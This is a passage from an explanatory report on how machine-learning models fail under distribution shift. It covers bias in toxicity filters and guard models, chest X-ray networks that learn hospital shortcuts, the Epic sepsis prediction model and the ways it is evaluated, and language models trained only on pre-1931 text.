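Odds of 1 are a probability of 50%, so the word alone raises the estimated chance of toxicity from 10% to 50%. In a friendly sentence that would otherwise get 5%, the word raises the estimate to 32%. Even if every label in this example is correct, the word becomes a shortcut because people rarely used it in the collected comments except to attack someone.

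The real figures were similar. In the Wikipedia comments, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, about 58% of comments containing "gay" were toxic. For "atheist" the share was about 9%, no higher than average. Early versions of the classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. A neural network can take context into account, but Dixon and colleagues explain that this one saw too few harmless uses of "gay" in training to be penalised for ignoring context.

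Their remedy was to add harmless examples. In the invented dataset, 400 more harmless comments containing the word would lower the toxic share of such comments to 10%, and the word would then carry almost no weight. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless. They chose the passages to balance the data at each comment length, because toxic comments tended to be short. For comparison, they trained another model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages.

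The researchers tested the models on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I hate all [group]". The added examples reduced the differences in false-positive rates between identity terms by 29%, while the random passages slightly increased them. AUC on ordinary comments fell only from 0.960 to 0.959. The remedy took little effort, but most of the disparity remained. It also works only for words that someone has thought to check, and the researchers drew up their list of 51 terms by hand.

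### Dialect and the people who label

Adding harmless examples would not help if raters marked them as toxic. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found evidence of this problem with African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not exclusive to them. They studied two collections of labelled tweets and used software to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words. In both, tweets in African American English were more likely to be labelled offensive or abusive.

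They then trained a classifier on each collection. The first wrongly flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in the English more typical of white users. It passed 1.1% of offensive or hateful tweets in African American English as harmless, compared with 7.9% of those in white-aligned English. The second classifier wrongly marked 26% of tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English. These rates treat the annotators' labels as correct. If annotators had wrongly labelled some harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, flagging similar tweets would have counted as correct, so the true disparity may have been larger.

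To find out whether the annotators contributed, Sap and colleagues asked paid online workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, scoring "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. Workers given no further information rated tweets in African American English 0.55 on average. When the researchers told other workers the tweet's likely dialect, or asked them to consider the author's likely race, the average fell to 0.44. Some workers may have lowered their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced, so 0.44 is not necessarily the right answer. But the tweets were the same, so the labels must have depended partly on what the workers knew about the author.

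Annotators' beliefs also affect what they label as toxic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2022 study in which Sap and colleagues measured annotators' attitudes. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. A filter trained on their labels would flag Black users' posts more often and miss more of the abuse directed at them.

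#### Collection and labelling

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists the make-up of a site's users, the prejudices of annotators and the way developers choose comments for labelling as possible sources of bias. The users and the choice of comments determine which texts enter the data, and they can bias a model even if every label is right, as with the word "gay" on Wikipedia. Developers then need to collect different texts. If annotators' prejudices have made the labels wrong, more texts labelled by the same people in the same way will repeat the error, so developers need different annotators or better instructions.

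Both problems can occur in one dataset. The smaller of the two tweet collections began with a search for 1,000 terms from an online database of hate speech. Annotators labelled 77% of the resulting tweets offensive, a far higher share than on Twitter as a whole. Such a search also finds tweets in which people use a slur among friends, and annotators who don't know the dialect may mislabel them. *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* (Shahi and Majchrzak, 2025) reviewed 140 publications and found that keyword searches were common, Twitter was the main source and English the main language.

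Outsiders can measure the disparities in Perspective. However, Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were, and Hartmann and colleagues conclude that nobody outside the company can tell whether the texts, the annotators or the instructions caused the bias.

### Drag queens and white nationalists

In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (2021), Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens. It rated a significant number of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Linguists have described "mock impoliteness" among LGBTQ people, who trade friendly insults that help them cope with hostility. Drag queens may call one another "bitch" as a term of endearment, for example. Leiden University's *Why a drag queen is given less exposure than a white supremacist* (2020) warns that automatically removing such language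 could take away their voice online.

The comparison shows two separate problems. Perspective scored friendly insults as toxic, which is an error by its own definition of toxicity. White nationalists can argue for racist policies politely, and a low rudeness score for their posts is correct by that definition. A site that uses rudeness to measure hate would miss these posts even if the classifier made no mistakes.

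Hate-speech filters can handle ordinary swearing well and still misjudge reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves. Röttger and colleagues tested four models on HateCheck, a set of test sentences they published in 2021 that includes harmless uses of both. The models handled the swearing almost perfectly but recognised only about 18% to 40% of the reclaimed slurs as harmless. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the models had seen plenty of harmless swearing during training but few slurs used in solidarity.

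### Filters on other people's text

Dialect bias persists in classifiers still in use. In November 2025, Ghimire's *How AI Fails* tested the open model toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the others. The average score for "identity hate" (attacks on a group) was about nine times as high for the African American English tweets, at 0.046 compared with 0.005. These tweets were also more likely to score above the toxicity threshold at all but the most extreme settings.

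Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, so some of the difference could reflect real abuse. Ghimire also tested an older model, not the successor its makers now recommend. Ghimire argues that the model linked the dialect with other unusual language, such as profanity, because the dialect was rare in the training data. That would explain the behaviour of an anomaly detector better than that of a classifier trained on labelled text, which should score a rare phrase highly only if similar phrases were labelled toxic. The correlation that Sap and colleagues found between dialect and labels is a more direct explanation.

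Filters can also fail when the type of abuse changes. In *ToxSyn-PT*, Brito, Dollis and colleagues (2026) trained the same Portuguese language model on three collections of social-media comments and on their own collection of text about minorities, generated with GPT-4o mini. Human annotators checked the labels in that collection's test set. The researchers also tested the models on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated English text about minorities, which they translated into Portuguese. The table shows the share of toxic texts that each model found.

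| Trained on | ToLD-BR (Twitter) | HateBR (Instagram) | OLID-BR (social media) | ToxiGen (minorities) | ToxSyn-PT (minorities) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToLD-BR | 78% | 60% | 70% | 9% | 0.4% |
| HateBR | 78% | 89% | 88% | 17% | 18% |
| OLID-BR | 95% | 91% | 94% | 19% | 20% |
| ToxSyn-PT | 17% | 51% | 47% | 77% | 94% |

The model trained on Twitter comments detected only 10 of the 2,472 toxic texts in ToxSyn-PT. The model trained on ToxSyn-PT failed less badly on social media, detecting about half the toxic comments in two of the collections. Brito and colleagues conclude that detecting insults on social media and detecting hatred of minorities are different tasks. Social-media abuse tends to be explicit, whereas one toxic text in ToxSyn-PT is a polite question about whether Muslims' "history of conflicts" complicates their wish for respect.

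Some of the gap may have other causes. A language model wrote both collections about minorities, so the model trained on ToxSyn-PT may have done well on ToxiGen partly because the two share a style. The collections may also define "toxic" differently, which would make the gap partly a case of concept shift. Shahi and Majchrzak found no common definition across the field, and report that adding a second training dataset helps when its definitions and content are similar to the first's.

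### Words and behaviour

Sabadin and colleagues argue in an October 2026 review that filters both flag harmless speech and miss real abuse because they classify messages by vocabulary, but the harm lies in what a message does, such as isolating or threatening someone. The review's example is the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from an adult grooming a child or from an older sibling planning a surprise. A filter that reads only the message cannot tell these apart, however much data it was trained on.

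The test of the claim about vocabulary used HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. One group of test sentences was harmless but resembled hate speech, for instance by quoting a hateful remark to criticise it. The other group was hateful but contained no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. A filter that relies on offensive words should do no better than chance at ranking the second group as more hateful than the first.

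A word list and a conventional toxicity classifier did about that badly. The word list's balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless sentences it classified correctly, was 0.43 to 0.53 depending on the language. The classifier's AUC was 0.52 to 0.64. Three guard models, which are language models trained to detect unsafe content, had AUCs of 0.54 to 0.87. Individual native speakers had a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.99, and the five systems did reliably worse than the native speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language.

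Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems still classify text largely by its surface form. This holds for the word list and the classifier but is too strong for the best guard models. The hateful sentences contained no offensive vocabulary, so an AUC of 0.87 in English is hard to explain by vocabulary alone. However, HateCheck has been public since 2021, and the models may have been trained on it. A model could also do worse than people because it captures a sentence's meaning imperfectly, or because its developers intended it to flag a wider range of content. The guard models were built to check requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech.

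The other half of the argument is that a filter based on behaviour would treat languages and dialects more equally, but this remains untested. The review found no public test set with matching harmful and harmless messages for grooming, coercion or scams. Its three authors work for or advise Tuteliq, which develops filters of this kind. Such a filter would have to analyse more private conversation, because it would depend on who was speaking and what they had said before.

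### Language models as moderators

With Perspective closing, many sites are turning to language models. In the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a Discourse representative said that customers of the forum software already used its AI tools for the same work and could adapt them to each community. Some guard models accept a written policy along with the comment, so a forum for drag queens could explain that its members insult one another affectionately. Hartmann and colleagues note that whoever writes the policy then controls the definition of toxicity.

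Sabadin and colleagues measured how much guard models reduce errors. The table gives the share of harmless lookalikes each system flagged and the share of implicit hate it missed. Qwen3Guard comes in several sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| System | English: harmless flagged | English: hate missed | Arabic: harmless flagged | Arabic: hate missed | Hindi in Latin letters: harmless flagged | Hindi in Latin letters: hate missed |
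|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53% | 61% | 4% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% | 44% | 52% | 58% | 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41% | 15% | 43% | 50% | 23% | 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26% | 9% | 29% | 63% | 20% | 77% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 61% | 1% | 69% | 16% | 57% | 40% |

In English, the larger Qwen3Guard flagged half as many harmless sentences as the classifier and missed about a fifth as much hate. PolyGuard caught nearly all the hate but also flagged most of the harmless sentences, which were deliberately difficult. The smaller Qwen3Guard still flagged 52% of reclaimed slurs, compared with roughly 60% to 82% for the models in the original HateCheck study. The test did not cover African American English, so it did not measure whether guard models treat that dialect more fairly.

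The improvement varied by language. In nine of the eleven languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 with the smaller Qwen3Guard to 0.81 with the larger one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi written in Latin letters, as people often write it online, it stayed at 0.54. The share of hate speech that the larger model missed differed by 69 percentage points between its best and worst languages, while the researchers estimate that chance would produce a gap of about 24 points.

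The low rate of false flags in Hindi could easily mislead on its own. The word list flagged no Hindi sentences, harmless or hateful, because its Hindi entries were in a different script. The guard models flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed the most hate. The older classifier, with an AUC of 0.64, ranked the Hindi sentences better than any of the guard models, so newer and larger models are not always better.

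PolyGuard's training languages included Arabic and Hindi, so training a filter on a language does not ensure that it works well in that language. Developers of multilingual guard models rely heavily on machine translations of English safety data, which may contain little of the slang and informal spelling that people use online. By contrast, native speakers wrote or checked the test sentences.

Errors may be worse in the languages with the least training data, and none of these eleven is among them. AfriHate, a project in which native speakers labelled hate speech in 15 African languages, found that models' performance depended heavily on the language. Its researchers also noted documented cases in the Global South where moderation was absent, and others where content was censored because of keywords taken out of context. According to a 2023 Amnesty International report cited by Sabadin and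 colleagues, Meta's moderation systems failed to respond properly to content targeting the Tigrayan community during the war in northern Ethiopia, while its recommendation algorithms spread that content further.

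## Chest X-ray models and sepsis alerts in hospitals

A medical model may treat a hospital's equipment or habits as signs of disease, much as a toxicity filter may treat a group's name as a sign of abuse because of where its training comments came from. The best evidence concerns models that read chest X-rays and software that warns of sepsis, a condition in which the body damages its own organs in response to an infection.

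### Networks that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran what they believed was the first test of whether neural networks that read X-rays work at hospitals that did not supply the training images. They used 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The table shows how well networks trained on the first two sources detected pneumonia.

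| Training images | AUC on NIH | AUC on Mount Sinai | AUC on both combined | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

A network trained on chest X-rays from either Mount Sinai or the NIH did worse on X-rays from the other hospital. A network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals' images separately. The combined score was higher because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's, so Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the images with pneumonia but only 20% of those without. A rule that ignored the content of the images and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image had an AUC of 0.861.

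To use that rule, a network has to detect where an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right were a strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital without them. In a typical NIH image, it could identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 of the 49 regions. Differences in scanners or image processing may be enough to tell the hospitals apart.

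Another experiment varied only the pneumonia rate at each hospital. Each training set came from 10,000 patients at each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had that rate, AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the shortcut raised AUC to 0.899 at the two hospitals and lowered it to 0.641 in Indiana.

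Even a network trained at a single hospital could use the make of scanner as evidence of pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). A network distinguished portable X-rays taken in the two departments without error in 6,254 images.

The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. Labelling also differed between hospitals, since Mount Sinai's images counted as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The network trained on images from both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana, so the more varied data may have helped despite containing a shortcut.

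### COVID-19 images from separate sources

Early in the pandemic, researchers had few X-rays of people with COVID-19, and many combined them with X-rays of other people from an unrelated collection. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach. Their 408 positive images came from websites and figures in scientific papers. Their negative images were the same 112,120 NIH X-rays that Zech and colleagues had used, all from 2015 or earlier. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly, so a network could classify the images correctly by recognising their source, without learning anything about the disease.

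The resulting networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models lost as much. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on images from elsewhere, even though their positive and negative training images came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the features the networks relied on. Maps of the most influential parts of each image often highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the estimated odds of COVID-19 for each image shifted towards the label that usually went with its new marker. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

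Testing at another hospital exposed these shortcuts because the markers there were different. DeGrave and colleagues warn that such a test will miss any shortcut that exists in both places. Suppose more men than women have COVID-19 in both the training and the test data. A network that recognises a patient's sex from the X-ray will do better than chance at both hospitals without detecting the disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise sex and the X-ray beam's direction in both datasets, and that both datasets also contained a difference in how patients were positioned. Shortcuts may therefore also explain some of the half of performance that remained at the other hospital.

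Zech and colleagues give a clearer example of a shortcut that could work across hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube in the chest, and a network may learn to detect the tube. Such a network would pass a test at any hospital where many of the patients with collapsed lungs had already been treated, but it could miss a new patient in the emergency department who has no tube yet. Failure at another hospital is therefore good evidence of a problem, but success there is weaker evidence that a model has learned the disease.

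Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found a way to check a dataset for shortcuts before training on it. They split 46,894 normal X-rays randomly in half and changed the sharpness of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart could learn only about sharpness, because no other feature differed consistently. When they ran this network on COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, it separated positive from negative images with an AUC of 0.84, so sharpness alone was a useful shortcut in that collection. A similar network for contrast reached 0.81. On three collections that medical professionals had assembled, both networks stayed close to 0.5, which is chance level.

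Zhang and colleagues also showed how much the choice of training images matters. A model trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on COVIDx but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three collections. They trained a second model on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, where the positive and negative images came from the same hospitals in the same months. Its AUC was 0.78 on Henry Ford images and stayed between 0.75 and 0.79 on the other collections. Someone who compared the models only on images from their own training collections would have chosen the COVIDx model, which barely worked on the others.

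### Shortcuts in newer X-ray models

Larger models and datasets have not eliminated shortcuts. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes software that edits a real X-ray to add one disease while leaving most of the picture unchanged. If a model assesses each disease separately, adding a mass to the lung should not raise its estimate for a hernia. Adding one condition changed every tested model's predictions for others. Ark+, a large general-purpose X-ray model, was the least affected, but an added lung mass still raised its scores for all the other conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points.

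Some edits added more than the intended condition. Radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92% of images edited to add fluid in the lungs and in 35% to 50% of those edited to add other conditions, so some of the changed predictions were probably correct. Training on edited images alongside real ones reduced the effect and improved accuracy, though mostly on images from the NIH, the source of the training set. For pneumonia, AUC rose from 0.678 to 0.746 on NIH images but only from 0.664 to 0.675 on images from Spain. The retrained model also tended to make the opposite mistake and underestimate a second disease, since each edit had added only one.

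Not all new studies look for shortcuts. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* (2026) tested a COVID-19 model at one outside hospital but acknowledges running no targeted checks, such as masking everything except the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues' warning therefore applies to its result.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Medical records reflect what staff did as well as the patient's illness, and a model can learn from both. Epic Systems, which has about 41% of the hospital market for electronic health records, offers a model within its software that estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis. Early warning could save lives, since each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

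The first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) lists demographic details, scans, laboratory results and medication among its inputs. The model gave every patient a new score every 15 minutes. If the score had reached 6, the threshold Epic recommended, a warning interrupted any doctor or nurse who opened the patient's record.

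Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on three sites. Outside researchers found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). Much of this range comes from differences in method. Dutta and colleagues trace the 0.83 to a study that used diagnosis codes to decide who had sepsis. The 0.47 comes from a University of Michigan study that counted only the scores patients received before treatment began. When later scores were included, the AUC in the same study was 0.62.

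The difference between 0.62 and 0.47 suggests that the model relied on a shortcut similar to the chest tube. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. A score that rises after the order will look like a correct prediction but give the doctor no new information.

An earlier Michigan study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), found that Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays. Epic and Michigan had tested the model against different labels. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's researchers did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but called a definition of sepsis based on billing codes alone "imprecise and not the one that is clinically meaningful".

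Performance also varied between hospitals when the researchers and method were the same. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained separate results for nine hospitals from a 2023 study. AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and the two lowest figures came from the two hospitals where sepsis was most common. Combining the nine results with two Michigan studies gave an average AUC of 0.65, well below Epic's range.

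In practice the warnings often came too late. Ostermayer and colleagues examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston in 2023. Only 7.6% of alerts were followed by sepsis within six hours, and the model detected just 14.7% of cases in that window. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero.

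### The second version in four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees, the same general method as Rotterdam's welfare model, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. Its scores run from 0 to 100 but are not risk percentages. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

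In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital stays, including emergency visits, at four American health systems that had just switched to the new version after tuning it. To compare the health systems, the researchers set each one's threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Stays | Stays with sepsis | AUC | Threshold | Patients without sepsis flagged | Precision | Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours |
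|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 54,420 | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% | 21 |

The new version beat the first version at every site and every threshold. On the same patients, the first version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 7% to 14%. But 74% to 87% of the patients the new version flagged still did not develop sepsis.

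Most alerts were wrong despite the high AUCs because sepsis is rare. For every 10,000 patients at MetroHealth, the model flagged about 108 with sepsis and 393 without it. In Oregon, the model had a lower AUC and flagged three times the share of patients without sepsis, but its precision was higher because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

The mix of patients also affects AUC. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group where 68% of visits were to an emergency department and ended without admission. AUC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department. A model can easily rank someone with a minor injury below someone who is gravely ill, so the same model will get a higher AUC at a hospital with many minor cases. The median stay at Emory and MetroHealth, which had the highest AUCs, was about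 five hours. Wong and colleagues add that the model seems better at detecting sepsis that patients have on arrival than sepsis that develops in hospital, which is more complex.

In calculating the 60% detection rate, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available, because the model's scores are unreliable that early without one. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. If they count as missed, Michigan's model caught only about 42% of all cases.

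### Scoring by patient or by prediction

The precision figures in the table are calculated per hospital stay. A patient who stays three days receives nearly 300 scores, and the model counts as correct if any score before the onset of sepsis crosses the threshold. If a score crosses it on Monday and sepsis begins on Thursday, the model is still counted as correct, though a nurse who examined the patient on Monday and found nothing wrong might consider the alert a false alarm.

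Researchers can instead judge each score by whether sepsis follows within a fixed time. With a 12-hour limit, the second version's AUC at the four health systems fell to 0.75–0.85 and its precision fell to 3–5%. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours, or 24 to 69 for each case in the next four.

Tuttle and colleagues found a larger difference at three hospitals of the Tufts Medicine system in the Boston area, where the second version ran without showing staff its scores. Over 31,951 hospital stays, AUC was 0.86 when measured by patient and 0.62 when measured by prediction. Precision fell from 14.5% to 4%, which means about 24 false alerts for every correct one.

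They argue that scoring by patient is biased in the model's favour. For patients with sepsis, their version of the method used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and so ignored any earlier false alarms. For patients without sepsis, it used the highest score of the whole stay. These patients also had much less time to set off a false alarm, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis.

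Tuttle and colleagues, who scored by prediction, calculated AUC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so the model's score did not benefit from predicting higher risk early in a stay, when sepsis is more likely. This may partly explain why their AUC was so much lower than those Wong and colleagues reported. Scoring by patient suits decisions about a whole stay, such as whom to put on a watch list, while scoring by prediction better reflects the experience of someone responding to alerts.

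Many hospitals silence alerts for several hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing them for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts but leave precision low. At Tufts, the same rule reduced AUC to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. Patients who later developed sepsis often had early false alarms, and each one silenced alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis.

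### Training on a hospital's own patients

Tuning adapts the model to local patients, equipment and record-keeping, much as retraining adapts a network detector to local traffic. Mass General Brigham trained the second version on about 250,000 of its own patient visits from early 2023, then ran it silently on 198,494 visits in 2024. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, precision was 20%, the top of the 14% to 20% range Epic reported from the three health systems where it developed the model. Performance did not decline during the almost six-month test.

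However, none of these studies isolates the effect of tuning. The second version differs from the first in its method, its inputs and the definition of sepsis used to train it, so local data may explain little of the improvement at the four health systems. Wong and colleagues had no untuned version for comparison. Tufts used an untuned version, whose patient-level AUC of 0.86 falls within the tuned systems' range of 0.82 to 0.92. That comparison is rough because the patients and methods differed, but it gives no sign of a large benefit from tuning. Running tuned and untuned copies on the same patients, without showing clinicians the alerts, would isolate the effect.

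Good results after tuning also don't show that a model transfers, because each of the four health systems tested its model on patients from the same place as the tuning data. Epic's method for building a model may transfer, but copying a finished setup is risky. Catching 60% of cases took a threshold of 37 at Emory and 14 at Michigan, so using Emory's threshold at Michigan would have missed many more patients. To test transfer, researchers would have to run Emory's tuned model at Michigan without changing it.

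A locally trained model can still learn local shortcuts, as Mount Sinai's two makes of scanner suggest. It can also struggle with differences between departments in the same hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) found that 95.1% of clinical measurements had a statistically significant link to sepsis in one hospital's emergency department, compared with 37.7% in its intensive care unit. Only lactate, a substance measured in blood, was consistently linked to sepsis in all nine departments studied.

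Small hospitals may have too few cases to train a model. The two smallest hospitals in Mass General Brigham had 102 sepsis cases between them in more than five months. They could rely on data from the rest of the group, which an independent rural hospital cannot do.

Even with local data, hospitals still have to choose a definition of sepsis, and the choice affects a model's measured performance. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three official definitions. AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for hospital quality reports, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (the research definition on which the model was trained), and 0.85 under the definition designed for public health surveillance. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

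The Sepsis-3 label also depends on what doctors do, because a patient counts as having sepsis only after receiving antibiotics and a test for infection. If the model flags someone whose sepsis the doctors never recognise, the records will show a false alarm. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order the test and the antibiotics, which can make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues consider this second effect a possible source of inflated accuracy, although sepsis rates did not change when the new version arrived. Mass General Brigham avoided this effect by hiding the scores from staff. AUC there still fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis.

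Similar caution applies to other sepsis models. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 34 studies and found an average AUC of 0.91, but estimated that a comparable model in a new setting could have an AUC anywhere from 0.66 to 0.98.

### Effects on patients

Better predictions help patients only if staff respond in time and would not have acted without them. In the four health systems, the second version's correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, which could be early enough to help. But Wong and colleagues did not measure whether patients received treatment sooner or survived more often.

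Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests better outcomes from an Epic sepsis model. After one health system introduced alerts based on the first version, the odds that a patient with sepsis would die in hospital fell by 44%. The study compared the periods before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes, so greater awareness of sepsis could have produced some of the fall. For example, if 20 of 100 recognised patients die, and staff then start to recognise 50 milder cases, one of them fatal, the death rate drops from 20% to 14% without anyone receiving better care.

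The harms are just as uncertain. Patel and colleagues list unnecessary tests and antibiotics, avoidable transfers to intensive care, and staff who stop paying attention to alerts. Low precision could plausibly cause these harms, but the validation studies counted false alerts without following the patients who triggered them. Of the 34 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, 31 used only past records. The one randomised study had 304 patients and tested a different model.

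## Language models trained only on old texts

Studies of hospital models can rarely separate the effect of the training data from other differences between hospitals. Language models allow a cleaner test because a researcher can train one from scratch only on text published before a cutoff date, which puts every later discovery and invention out of distribution. If the model then solves a problem in a modern programming language, and no later text slipped into its training data, it must have worked out the answer from the older text and the prompt.

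An ordinary chatbot can't serve this purpose, because telling it to speak like a Victorian doesn't remove what it learned about the 20th century. Fine-tuning (further training on a small, chosen set of examples) doesn't remove that knowledge either, although fine-tuning on old bird names can make a modern model answer as if it were the 19th century. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and notes that such models have no later knowledge to suppress. A cutoff date is also easier to state than a list of dangerous topics to remove, though it is hard to enforce.

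### Talkie and its modern twin

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model released in April 2026. At the time, it was the largest model trained only on old texts that its developers knew of. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The developers also trained a second model on modern web pages, using the same design and amount of computation, so that differences between the two models would come from the text.

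On average, talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Some questions made no sense from the standpoint of 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy.

The rest of the gap may come largely from transcription errors rather than the age of the ideas. Software had to transcribe all the old text from paper, and older transcription programs garble many words. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on raw machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, using the same computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

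A harder test used HumanEval, a set of short problems in Python, a programming language created decades after talkie's cutoff. Each model was given a few Python functions as examples and 100 attempts at each problem, and one correct attempt was enough. Models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than web-trained models, whose training data included code. The old-text models' correct answers were all one-line programs, such as adding two numbers, or small changes to an example. One problem included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the task was to write a function to decode it. The old-text model solved it by copying the encoder and changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

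Levine and colleagues think this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But in 100 attempts, a model that copies an example and varies a symbol or two might produce the minus sign by luck. The old-text models also solved slowly but steadily more problems as the researchers scaled up training, which is better evidence of generalisation. Old prose may therefore teach something useful for programming, although better copying could explain part of the improvement.

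### Measuring what a model finds surprising

A token is more surprising when a language model gives it a lower probability. To compare texts, researchers add up the surprise of all the tokens in each text and divide by the text's length in bytes. In plain English text, each letter, space or punctuation mark takes one byte.

bits per byte = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

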